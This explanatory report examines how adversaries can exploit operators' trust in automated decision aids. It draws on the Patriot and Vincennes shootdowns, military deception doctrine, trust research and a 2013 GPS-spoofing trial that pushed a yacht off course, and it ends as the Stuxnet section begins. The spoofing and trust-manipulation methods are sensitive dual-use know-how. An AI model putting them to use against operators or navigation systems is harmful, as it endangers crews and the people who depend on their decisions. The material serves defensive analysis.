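# How adversaries exploit operators' trust in automated decision aids

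## How operators decide whether to rely on a decision aid

A decision aid is an automated system that gives readings, alerts, classifications or recommendations to an operator, the person who makes or approves the decision. Air-defence crews use such aids to tell missiles from aircraft, and pilots use them to watch their engines. Electricity companies may soon use them too. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that recommends how to keep a power grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. The operator and the aid form a human-AI team, and the outcome depends on their joint decision. Operators can seldom verify the aid's output, so they rely on signs that it is working properly, and an adversary who can tamper with those signs can steer the decision.

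### A minute to decide

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles with Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them. The screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, flying straight at them. They had about one minute to respond. They queried the track through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded signal. They got no reply and fired. Their missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait and killed both of its crew.

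The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings on why a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because its changing flight path would have led Patriot to reclassify it. But the US Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. American investigators found no negligence by the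 Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The IFF query was a much weaker independent check than it seemed. Patriot already counted a missing IFF reply among the features of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply, which seemed to confirm the symbol, was partly the same evidence counted twice.

Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle to checking an aid's output, and lack of an independent source is another. Some operators have both time and a source but still cannot check the output, because there is no agreed right answer. Wenskovitch and colleagues found it hard to score a grid operator's decisions because several different actions can prevent the same problem. An operator who could verify every output would have little need for the aid.

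### Trust, reliance and cues

Trust helps operators decide whether to rely on a decision aid. *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. An operator who trusts a decision aid expects it to perform its task. Reliance is the behaviour of going along with the aid's output.

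Trust makes operators more likely to rely on an aid, but other factors also affect their decision. An operator who trusts an aid may not have time to switch it on, and a heavy workload may lead a doubtful colleague to use it anyway. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) notes that the link between the trust people report and what they do in the moment varies widely. After an attack, operators may therefore behave differently even if a questionnaire finds that their trust has not fallen.

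One of the models in that review, by Gao and Lee, makes the relation explicit. Trust on the *n*th occasion is

T(n) = (1 − s) · T(n−1) + s · B(n) + ε(n)

where T(n−1) is the trust left over from the occasion before, B(n) is what the operator now believes about the aid's capability, s is the speed at which new impressions displace old ones, and ε(n) is random noise. Self-confidence, the operator's trust in their own manual skill, follows an equation of the same form. The operator's preference for the aid is trust minus self-confidence.

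In an invented example, trust is 0.9, s is 0.2, and the operator's belief in the aid drops to 0.1 and stays there. Ignoring noise, trust falls to 0.74 on the next occasion and is still 0.36 after five. An operator whose self-confidence stays at 0.5 would prefer the aid for three more decisions. Trust therefore has inertia, and the aid's real capability affects trust only through B, the operator's belief about that capability.

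A trust cue is anything observable from which an operator infers whether the aid is right, such as a confidence figure or a run of past successes. A trust heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding from the cue whether to rely on the aid, without checking the output itself ("above 90 per cent, accept"). The Patriot crew's cues were a symbol and a silence, and their training had supplied the heuristic.

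### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is on the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, where operators rely on the aid when it does not deserve it. Distrust tends to lead to disuse, where they reject an aid that would have helped. There are four possible outcomes, depending on the state of the aid and whether the operator relies on it.

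| | Operator relies on the aid | Operator does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is sound | Calibrated trust: good advice, used | Unjustified distrust: good advice, wasted |
| Aid is failing or compromised | Unjustified trust: bad advice, followed | Calibrated trust: bad advice, caught |

An attacker wants the team either to trust an aid that is wrong or to distrust one that works. In the first case, the team bases a decision on a false output. In the second, it stops using the aid, which the attacker can achieve without damaging it.

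Trust that matches an aid's long-run accuracy offers limited protection against a brief attack. Lee and See distinguish this calibration from temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows the aid's capability from moment to moment. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, an operator who expects that accuracy is perfectly calibrated over a year but badly wrong during the ten minutes when an opponent is feeding the classifier false signals.

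Operators have both relied on an aid that was wrong and failed to rely on one that was right, in cases where no adversary had tampered with the aid. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot losses of 2003 with the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried AEGIS, a system whose automation closely resembles Patriot's. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. They seem not to have taken in what the system showed, so they did not rely on it, but it is less clear that they distrusted it.

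The Army taught its crews to trust Patriot, while the Navy gave people the main role in identifying targets and warned in one training manual that the IFF equipment might be faulty. Each service had the kind of disaster that its approach made more likely. Raising or lowering trust across the board reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Both become less likely only when operators adjust their trust to how well the aid is working.

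*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces these accidents to flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops software. The British inquiry's criticism of Patriot's loose criteria supports that view. Bad software explains why a false symbol appeared on the screen, but trust still helps explain why the crew acted on it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes their definition, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Following a wrong instruction is an error of commission, and missing a problem because no alert went off is an error of omission.

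*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a classic 1998 experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator. The experimenters set off an engine-fire alert while the other engine readings stayed normal, and every pilot shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55 per cent of the wrongly loaded data and other failures that the automation did not flag, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. The sample was small, and some pilots may have shut the engine down out of ordinary caution, since doing so is less dangerous than letting it burn, but they had evidence against a fire in the cockpit readings.

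Work by Skitka and her colleagues suggests that the pilots would have been less careless without an aid. In an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those who had only the instruments responded far more often to the events on which the aid failed. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared the same events with and without an aid and likewise traced errors of omission to the aid's presence. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on everything else. Relying on the aid therefore helped except when it failed, and an adversary can choose when it fails instead of waiting for a random failure.

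Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

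In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues report, students looked at about 200 slides of army terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one experiment, an automated detector gave its verdict before they answered. Students were more likely to err by following the detector when it was wrong (a probability of 0.27) than by ignoring it when it was right (0.13). The pattern held whether they had been told the detector was 60, 75 or 90 per cent accurate. These results do not suggest that people simply divide into those who overtrust machines and those who undertrust them.

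In the other experiments, the students saw the detector's verdict only after giving their own answer. At the end, they could win cafeteria coupons for correct answers and had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own. The comparison is indirect evidence, as Dzindolet and colleagues say, because errors on single slides and one choice at the end are different measures. But if the comparison holds, the order in which an interface presents information can affect whether similar people rely on an aid too much or too little.

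These results are old by AI standards, and most of the participants were students or civilian pilots, though later studies have tested soldiers and cadets. Konaev and colleagues point out that the early aids followed fixed rules, and that more sophisticated systems could make people either more willing to defer, because the systems are impressive, or more reluctant, because nobody can follow their reasoning.

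### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* reviews 101 papers, published between January 2002 and June 2013 and containing 127 eligible experiments. It sorts the variation in trust, such as why one operator trusts an aid that another ignores, into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation before encountering a particular system. It varies with age, personality and culture, and is a poor guide to who will be fooled. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

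Situational trust depends on how hard the task is, how much else the operator has to do, and how frightened or tired they are. It can change within minutes, and for reasons unrelated to the aid.

Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system, including training. It shifts as the operator watches the aid succeed or fail.

Konaev and colleagues apply the scheme to another Patriot accident, on 2 April 2003, when the system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to ready. Because Patriot was in automatic mode, the order led to a launch within seconds, and the pilot died. Konaev and colleagues cite the operators' youth and junior rank as dispositional factors. The situation was a war in which the crews feared chemical attack, and the crews had learned to trust the system from drills and from the Army's air-defence culture. This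 is a reconstruction, since nobody measured those operators' trust, but it helps to show which layers an opponent can influence. An opponent can do little about operators' character but can much more easily affect time pressure and the aid's apparent record.

### Judging by what is visible

Operators need to know whether the aid's current output is correct, but they usually cannot tell. So they answer an easier question, such as whether the aid looks well made, whether its output is stated confidently, or whether anyone has complained about it. They then treat that answer as if it settled whether the output is correct, often without noticing. This is called heuristic substitution, and Thompson has applied the concept to military deception.

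*Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson et al., 2025) traces research on the simple cues people use to judge credibility to Tversky and Kahneman's work on heuristics in the 1970s, and reviews the cues identified since. Statements seem truer to people who have seen them before, and fluency, the ease with which information comes to mind, seems to contribute to this effect. People also give more weight to sources that appear to have authority, and a source's attractiveness affects how credible it seems. Much of this evidence concerns headlines and factual statements, so applying it to operators reading a radar screen is an inference, though a reasonable one.

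*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "machine heuristic", the assumption some people make that automation is safer and more trustworthy than humans. Appearance also affects trust. In a study that Lee and See cite, online customers from Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted a simple design but differed in how much they trusted a complex one, with the Finns the most wary.

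A system's reputation can do the most damage, because it influences people who have never seen the system perform. In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches, for embezzlement. Kahn and colleagues partly blame a myth that systems are infallible. Despite substantial evidence of errors in the accounts, those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

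None of this makes operators foolish. Substitution works tolerably well as long as the visible thing and the hidden thing go together, and with a well-built aid they mostly do. Four cues carry most of the weight in practice:

- Displays, such as a confidence figure or the symbol on a radar track, are informative because designers derive them from the same data as the output, so that poor data should show up as low confidence.
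- Alerts are informative because engineers set them to go off at readings that tend to come before trouble, which also gives an operator some reason to read silence as safety.
- A track record is informative because an aid that has usually been right on a task will probably be right again while the task and the conditions stay the same.
- Explanations are informative because an operator can compare the aid's stated reasons with what they know of the situation, and a wrong conclusion often rests on a reason that looks wrong.

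## Military deception doctrine and the argument for attacking trust

Armed forces have written rules for misleading an opponent, and most of the thinking in them predates automated decision aids. The main American text is Joint Publication 3-13.4. The 2012 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), circulated freely, but the Pentagon restricted distribution of the 2017 revision (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). A scanned copy of the revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, is now online. It appears to be still in force, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated March 2025, shows no successor. The U.S. Army's public manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), gives the fullest explanations.

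These texts are about deceiving commanders, but their method also applies to an operator at a screen, because both have to act on evidence that an opponent may have staged.

### The target and the aim

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define military deception as deliberately misleading an adversary's decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps one's own mission. A false belief is only a step towards that. Under the heading "see, think, do", planners ask whether the target will see the staged event, whether they will take it for real, and what they will then do. A typical objective is for the enemy to keep its armoured reserve out of the way until 36 hours after the attack begins.

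The target of a military deception is the person with the authority to make the decision the deceiver wants. The radars, satellites and analysts that supply this person with information are conduits. Any point on a conduit that combines, summarises or slants the information is a filter. A decision aid is a filter because it takes in sensor data and passes on a symbol or a recommendation. A false radar echo works only if it gets through the aid and an operator acts on it.

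Filters can change or delay a message, so a deceiver has to know how the aid will treat a false signal. But once the aid has accepted the signal, the operator sees the aid's conclusion, made more credible by the aid's reputation, and may never see the raw evidence. The false missile symbol reached the Patriot crew this way in March 2003. No adversary had planted it, but a deceiver would have used the same path.

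A target who believes a deception can also act in a way the deceiver did not want. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an example from the Second World War, when an American unit of 1,100 men specialised in simulating forces that did not exist. In one operation, the Germans believed in a fake build-up of tanks. Expecting to be overrun, their army commander attacked first, which the Americans had not wanted. An attacker who plants a false alarm on an operator's screen runs the same risk, since the operator may respond in a way the attacker did not plan for.

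### Increasing and decreasing ambiguity

Ambiguity-increasing deception offers the target several plausible accounts of events, so that they hesitate, spread their forces thinly or do nothing. Ambiguity-decreasing deception convinces the target of a single false account, making them, in the words of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "very certain and very wrong".

Operation Bodyguard, which protected the 1944 Normandy landings, used both ambiguity-increasing and ambiguity-decreasing deception. The Allies threatened invasions through Norway and the Balkans, which gave the Germans more places to worry about, and persuaded them that any landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. The U.S. Army recommends the first kind of deception against indecisive, risk-averse commanders and the second kind against strong-minded ones who accept risk. It considers the second kind harder to plan because the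 deceiver needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's procedures and intelligence systems.

In a human-AI team, decreasing ambiguity naturally produces unjustified trust, because the operator becomes sure of a false output. Unjustified distrust usually comes from increasing ambiguity until the operator no longer knows whether to believe the aid. The match is not exact, since operators can also be certain that a working aid has broken down, and they then lack information about everything it was monitoring.

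Making an enemy distrust its own instruments is not a new aim. The 2012 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's military deception doctrine says deception may cause adversaries to doubt "their own intelligence gathering systems". The 2017 revision instead refers to adversaries doubting their own intelligence assessments.

The mere possibility of deception can cause such doubt. The U.S. Army describes a German aircraft that got lost early in the Second World War and made a forced landing in Belgium. Its passengers were carrying top-secret plans for attacking Belgium and Holland, and they failed to burn them in time. The Belgians thought the Germans could not have been so careless and decided the plans must be a trick, but by the Army's account they were genuine. An operator who has heard that an enemy can tamper with an aid may dismiss a correct warning for similar reasons.

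### Magruder's principle and conditioning

According to Magruder's principle, it is generally easier to get someone to keep a belief they already hold than to change it. The principle is named after John Magruder, a general in the American Civil War who had to slow George McClellan's advance on Richmond. McClellan overestimated the size of the army he faced, and Magruder encouraged that belief. The Allies did much the same before the Normandy landings. They learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his advisers expected a landing at the Pas-de-Calais, where the crossing was short and air cover easier, and they reinforced that expectation.

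The principle suggests that an attacker should choose a goal that fits what operators already think of a decision aid, because it is easier to get trusting operators to accept a false output and doubtful ones to ignore a true output. By this reasoning, the Patriot crews' training would have made them easier to deceive with a false missile track than to talk into doubting a real one.

Magruder's principle is a maxim with looser evidence than its name suggests. The U.S. Army takes its deception maxims from *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* and says they come from game theory, history, social science and decision analysis. The historical cases are mostly famous successes, which show that reinforcing a belief can work but not how often it fails. Still, the principle is consistent with people's well-documented tendency to look for information that supports their existing opinions.

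Conditioning means repeating a harmless pattern until the target stops reacting to it, or comes to depend on it. It works because people often miss small changes, even when they add up to a large one. The Army's examples are German radar jamming in 1942 and Egyptian mobilisations in 1973. A series of feints can also leave defenders slow to respond when the real attack comes in the same place.

The Army pairs conditioning with the "law of small numbers", the tendency to draw general conclusions from a few cases. If operators come to rely on an aid after a handful of correct outputs rather than hundreds, an adversary may need to arrange only that handful.

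### Trust as a vulnerability

In 1996 the US Air Force paid researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo to study how an enemy might interfere with decisions that people make with automated help. Llinas, Drury and colleagues reported their findings in *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (1998). Their decision aid was a generic data-fusion system, which combines reports from many sensors into one estimate of what is out there and how threatening it is. They assumed that commanders and analysts would all have such tools but would still depend on their own judgement to interpret the results.

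Llinas and colleagues examined how an enemy could target both the automated aid and its human operator. They traced the information that the fusion process needs at each step and considered where an enemy could corrupt it. On the human side, they listed trust and confidence among the factors that make aided decisions vulnerable, along with stress, task complexity, interface design and operator training. They also sketched a two-player game in which one side degrades the other's information. The report is a preliminary analysis and does not test an attack on trust. It recommends more research in two areas, one of which is how people come to trust automation.

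Engineers had studied trust mainly to prevent accidents. The Buffalo work treated it as something an enemy could exploit. An adversary could combine this idea with conditioning by letting operators succeed with a cue often enough that they keep attending to it after it has become false.

In 2000 Colin Drury, one of the report's authors, published a questionnaire with Jiun-Yin Jian and Ann Bisantz that researchers still use widely to measure how far people trust an automated system. The shared author and the report's recommendation suggest that the questionnaire grew out of the Air Force programme. Bisantz and Younho Seong later studied how people respond to an aid that may have been sabotaged.

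Twenty years later, machine learning revived the subject. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, argued that deception had always been aimed at humans and would now be aimed at machines as well. They open with a scenario in which an American tank brigade's computer-vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading the crews to shoot at their own side and kill six soldiers. The scenario is based on a real incident in which people made the same mistake without such a system, so it illustrates a risk but doesn't show that automation makes it worse.

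Waltzman and Szayna say that the people who run a learning system may know what its designers meant it to learn but cannot be sure what it did learn. They add that someone who watches the system perform well for long enough may be lulled into a false sense of security.

Jacob Simpson's *Operations in deception* (2020), published on The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, considers a future "sensing grid", a network of algorithms that merges intelligence from every source into one picture, predicts what the enemy will do and recommends a response. The algorithms sort events into normal and abnormal, and an opponent who knew how they did this could keep its preparations within what they classify as normal. An opponent could also mislead the grid's designers in peacetime. Since nobody has real data on future wars, much of the training data will have to be simulated, and the simulations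 will reflect whatever the designers believe about their enemy.

But for Simpson, the purpose of these methods is to make the enemy lose trust in its own system. Commanders who keep second-guessing the grid will decide more slowly and eventually use it less. Simpson thinks one successful deception might damage their trust permanently, but also expects the grid to learn from its early mistakes. If both predictions are right, commanders would go on ignoring the grid's advice after it had become good again.

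Some evidence suggests that a single failure does disproportionate harm. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) followed 75 people through 40 rounds of a memory task in which an automated aid helped them recognise images. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. The harm may not be permanent, however. In Gao and Lee's model, trust returns gradually as the operator's belief in the aid returns. The exception would be operators who have switched the aid off, because they no longer see anything that could change their minds.

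### Thompson's two goals

*Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, combines deception doctrine with the psychology of trust. Thompson argues that armed forces want AI because it can quickly turn large amounts of data into usable information, and the side that acts faster can choose when and where to fight. A human-AI team has this advantage only while the operator trusts the aid. Operators who don't trust it will either check its outputs so closely that they lose the time they had gained, or stop using it. Thompson concludes that an opponent should try to undermine that trust.

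Thompson divides the influences on trust into rational, affective and normative factors. Broadly, rational factors are evidence of how well the aid works, affective factors are feelings about it, and normative factors are expectations that come from the user's group or institution. Only the rational factors are directly connected to whether the aid is trustworthy, but operators may rely on their feelings or their unit's expectations instead, through heuristic substitution. An adversary who can influence those feelings and expectations can change the operators' trust without touching the aid. For instance, a rumour that the enemy had hacked the aid might lower their trust even if it still worked perfectly.

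The adversary can try to create either unjustified trust or unjustified distrust, which Thompson calls "unjustified mistrust". These are the two errors in the earlier table of trust and reliance, but Thompson treats them as objectives for a deception planner rather than as faults to design out, as engineers had.

Thompson based this conceptual thesis on existing research and ran no experiment, so it does not measure how far such an attack would shift trust or how long the shift would last.

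Thompson's division of trust factors can also make the rational ones seem safer than they are. A confidence figure and a long run of correct answers are both rational reasons to trust an aid, but they are evidence, and an adversary can falsify evidence. An operator who ignored feelings and social pressure and relied only on the displays, alerts, record and explanations could still be attacked through all four. Adversaries can also work through feelings and norms, as Thompson describes, but this is probably less important for operators who work with instruments all day.

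### Many sensors and a "deception gap"

More recent military writing suggests that deception is becoming harder and warns that democracies are bad at it. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a think-tank report that draws on the war in Ukraine, finds that the spread of systems fed by military and commercial sensors has made it harder to mislead an opponent. It urges democratic armed forces to revise their doctrine, training and equipment, partly to avoid being deceived themselves. The US Marine Corps had already begun revising its doctrine, and in June 2024 it announced a new deception manual in *Availability of Marine Corps Tactical Publication (MCTP) 3-32F, Deception* (2024).

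New America also considers it very likely that a "deception gap" has opened between authoritarian and democratic militaries. It attributes the gap to new technology and a cultural readiness to deceive, and expects authoritarian governments to share what they learn about deception with one another. This is a Western judgement about countries such as Russia and China, not a statement of their own doctrine. The cultural explanation is weaker than the technological one, because several of the best-documented successes in the American manuals were Allied deceptions.

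As an army adds sensors, it becomes harder to hide from but more dependent on decision aids. No commander can read thousands of sensor feeds, so software has to combine and interpret them.

### Five premises

Taken together, these works support an argument for attacking trust instead of the aid itself. It has five premises:

1. The cues that operators use are proxies for the aid's reliability.
2. An attacker can change a cue more cheaply than the reliability it stands for.
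3. An attacker can find out which cues operators use.
4. Operators do not notice the change in time.
5. No independent check intervenes.

If all five premises hold, an attacker can steer the operator's decision by changing what the operator sees. Each is plausible, but the argument needs all of them at once. If, for illustration, each held independently in 80 per cent of cases, all five would hold together in only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An attacker could still exploit that third by waiting for a favourable case, since the defender cannot choose which case to face.

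Cues are proxies for an aid's reliability, but some are arguably close to direct measurements. An operator who has seen an aid give 500 answers and knows that 490 were right has measured its reliability, at least on those tasks. Experienced operators often have this kind of knowledge, and it should protect them.

But knowing an aid's long-run accuracy offers little protection during a brief attack. People also make imperfect use of the evidence they have. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants' trust was subject to outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out, and to a contrast effect, in which the last experience affects how people see the next one. The task was a memory test without an enemy, so the result provides little evidence of how large these effects would be in combat. It does suggest that trust can diverge from an aid's reliability even when people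 watch the aid perform.

There is a stronger case against the premise that cues take less effort to change than an aid's reliability. To alter a good confidence display convincingly, an attacker may have to corrupt the data behind it, which amounts to attacking the aid itself. More generally, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that deception often takes substantial effort and resources that a commander could have used against the enemy directly.

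With machine learning, an attacker may be able to corrupt the data without breaking into anything. Waltzman and Szayna cite an experiment in which a vision system mistook a revolver for a mousetrap after someone had merely rotated it in the scene. Such a false input makes one output wrong but leaves the software intact and the aid as reliable as before on everything else. The deceiver can also follow the U.S. Army's advice to its own planners, which is to use as little false information as they can and to surround it with things the target can verify.

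The effort needed to attack trust depends on the cue. A single reading may take little effort to forge. A long record of success takes a lot of effort if the attacker has to supply real successes to build it, as in conditioning. Destroying trust is probably easier than building it, since failures affect trust more than successes do. The premise that attacking trust is easy is therefore most likely to hold for brief attacks and for attacks that aim at distrust.

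**Attackers can learn the cues.** To make an adversary certain and wrong, planners have to understand what the adversary already believes, which requires close cooperation with intelligence, according to an undated article in War on the Rocks. They also need feedback on whether the deception is working. The Allies had it before Normandy because they were reading German codes, but few attackers have such access. Feedback can also be misleading, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a commander who has discovered a deception may pretend to believe it so that the enemy keeps wasting effort on it. Similarly, an attacker may think a crew is still relying on a forged cue after the crew has stopped.

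Operators learn many of their rules from the same manuals and instructors, so an attacker may not have to do the difficult work of learning how one operator thinks. The U.S. Army assumes that its enemies have read its doctrine and probably understand how it operates. Anyone who knew the Patriot crews' training could have predicted their readiness to fire. Even good standard procedures have this drawback, because an attacker needs to discover a shared rule only once. The attacker still can't be sure that a particular crew is following the rule at a particular moment, which makes a complicated attack riskier than a simple one.

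Operators often notice deception, although the argument for attacking trust assumes that they will not notice in time. The 2012 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's military deception doctrine lists discovery by the target as one way a deception can fail, along with the target never receiving the story or not believing it. People react strongly when they see an aid fail, and those who expect trickery can be suspicious even of the truth, as the Belgians were.

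However, people usually notice the failure, which in many tasks shows only after the decision. The Patriot crew learned too late that their target was a Tornado. Trust also lags behind belief, as in Gao and Lee's model. People can also see that something is wrong without knowing that an enemy caused it. The British radar operators of 1942 noticed the interference but blamed the atmosphere.

This premise is also unnecessary for one of the two goals, creating unjustified distrust. An attacker with that goal may benefit if operators notice the tampering, because the discovery gives them a reason to doubt the aid. Only telling operators about possible attacks, as a defence, could therefore create some of the distrust the attacker wants.

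**No independent check intervenes.** Military deception doctrine contains an objection to this assumption. "Jones' dilemma", named after the British scientist Reginald Victor Jones, is that deception generally becomes harder as the target gains more sources with which to confirm the real situation. A single source that contradicts the story can ruin it. Modern forces have many sources, so an attacker who has fooled one aid still has to deal with the other sources.

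The second half of the dilemma favors the deceiver. The more sources the deceiver manipulates, the more convincing the deception becomes, because the target takes their agreement as confirmation. The defense then depends on whether the sources are really separate. The Patriot crew's IFF query, for instance, was not fully separate from the missile symbol. A data-fusion aid may also combine ten sensors into one symbol, and the operator cannot tell from the symbol whether all ten agreed or one outweighed the rest.

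A check also has to be finished before the decision, and someone has to be willing to act on the result. Even so, a defender can do more about this premise than about the others. Operators' habits of mind are hard to change and a defender can't control an enemy's budget, but an organisation can decide what evidence its operators see, where that evidence comes from and how long they have to look at it.

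## Forged readings and confidence displays

An attacker can break the link between an aid's performance and its display, so that the display stays reassuring while the aid fails, or looks alarming while the aid works. The result is a gap between what the aid does and what it shows. There are three ways to open it:

- With counterfeit input, the attacker feeds the aid false signals and the aid reports them faithfully. Its software is intact, so inspecting the software reveals nothing. Only another source of information about the outside world can expose the attack.
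- With a tampered display, the attacker changes the values somewhere between the sensors and the screen. The true measurement may still exist inside the system, and anyone who can read it before the point of tampering will see the difference.
- With hidden degradation, the attacker makes the aid less accurate in a way that its confidence figure does not register. Operators can discover this only by comparing the aid's answers with what turns out to be true.

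### Counterfeit GPS signals on a yacht

Spoofing means feeding a system counterfeit signals that it accepts as genuine. The military signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS) are unpredictable by design, but the civil ones are easy to imitate because they are unencrypted, carry no authentication and follow a public specification. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe how they spoofed the civil signals aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht, in June 2013 with the captain's cooperation.

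The yacht was about 30 miles off the Italian coast, on its way from Monaco to Rhodes. From the upper deck, the researchers broadcast faint false signals from a box the size of a briefcase. These slowly overpowered the genuine ones, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). Spoofing triggers no alarms on a ship's navigation equipment, unlike jamming, which simply blocks the signal. The trial went like this:

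1. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways off its planned line at half a metre per second, slowly enough to pass for the effect of an ocean current.
2. The crew saw the drift on the electronic chart and steered back towards the line.
3. The chart showed the yacht on its line again. In reality it had been on the line before the correction and was now off it.
4. The false drift continued, and the crew kept correcting for it.

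At that rate the yacht would be 200 metres off course in about seven minutes. Without ever touching the steering, the researchers then quadrupled the drift and stopped it once the yacht was about 700 metres from its line, which left the yacht on a parallel course.

The chart reassured the crew, and it probably helped that every correction seemed to work. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, said that everyone on board could feel the ship turn, but the crew had ordered the turn, so the sensation matched the display. Although the crew knew about the experiment in advance, The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that they could not detect the changes of course, which were subtle and happened out of sight of land.

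Navigators can check GPS against dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed through the water. Dead reckoning does not measure currents, so navigators usually estimate the current by comparing the dead-reckoned position with the GPS position. A slow false drift in the GPS therefore looks like a current. The check relies on the system it is meant to test, much as the Patriot crew's IFF query did.

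Bhatti and Humphreys built a detector that raises an alarm when GPS and dead reckoning disagree by more than wind and currents normally explain. When they ran it on the yacht's data after the trial, it missed the slow drift entirely. It caught the faster drift before the yacht was 700 metres off in four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the tests. They calculated that the worst kind of attack would have about a 90 per cent chance of pushing a ship out of bounds undetected if the ship had to stay within 200 metres of its line, and almost no chance if it could safely stray seven kilometres. Dead reckoning therefore protects a ship in open ocean far better than one approaching a harbour.

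Near land, a crew can also compare radar echoes with the coastline on the chart. Bhatti and Humphreys think this would improve security considerably if crews did it properly. But the echoes and the chart often line up badly even on a normal day, so many crews don't try, or would not trust a mismatch. The yacht was too far out for its radar to reach the shore. A second GPS receiver would have given the same false position. The clearest evidence was the yacht's wake, which curved while the chart showed a straight line.

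The trial involved one cooperative crew and a transmitter a short distance from the ship's antennas, so a hostile attacker would have a harder job. It shows that the bridge equipment of the time gave crews little help in detecting spoofing, but it does not measure how often they would fall for it.

The grounding of the cruise liner Royal Majesty shows how much contrary evidence a crew can overlook even without an attacker. In June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, its GPS antenna cable came loose, and the crew didn't notice that the unit had switched to dead reckoning. The position error grew to 31 kilometres. Near Nantucket, the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. A lookout then saw blue and white water ahead, but the crew still trusted the displayed position because the GPS had been so reliable. The ship ran aground minutes later.

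Afterwards, manufacturers made the loss of a GPS signal more obvious, and spare receivers became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because the signal never disappears and the spare receiver accepts the same counterfeit signal. As Bhatti and Humphreys write, "fraud is different from faults". GPS spoofing can affect aircraft as well as ships, causing false warnings in the cockpit.

### Recorded normal values at Natanz

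The yacht's receiver reported the signals that reached it, but Stuxnet replaced measurements on their way to the screen. This malicious software, discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It attacked industrial controllers, which are small computers that read sensors and drive valves and motors. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its goal as making the controllers work as the attacker intended while hiding the changes from the equipment's operator.

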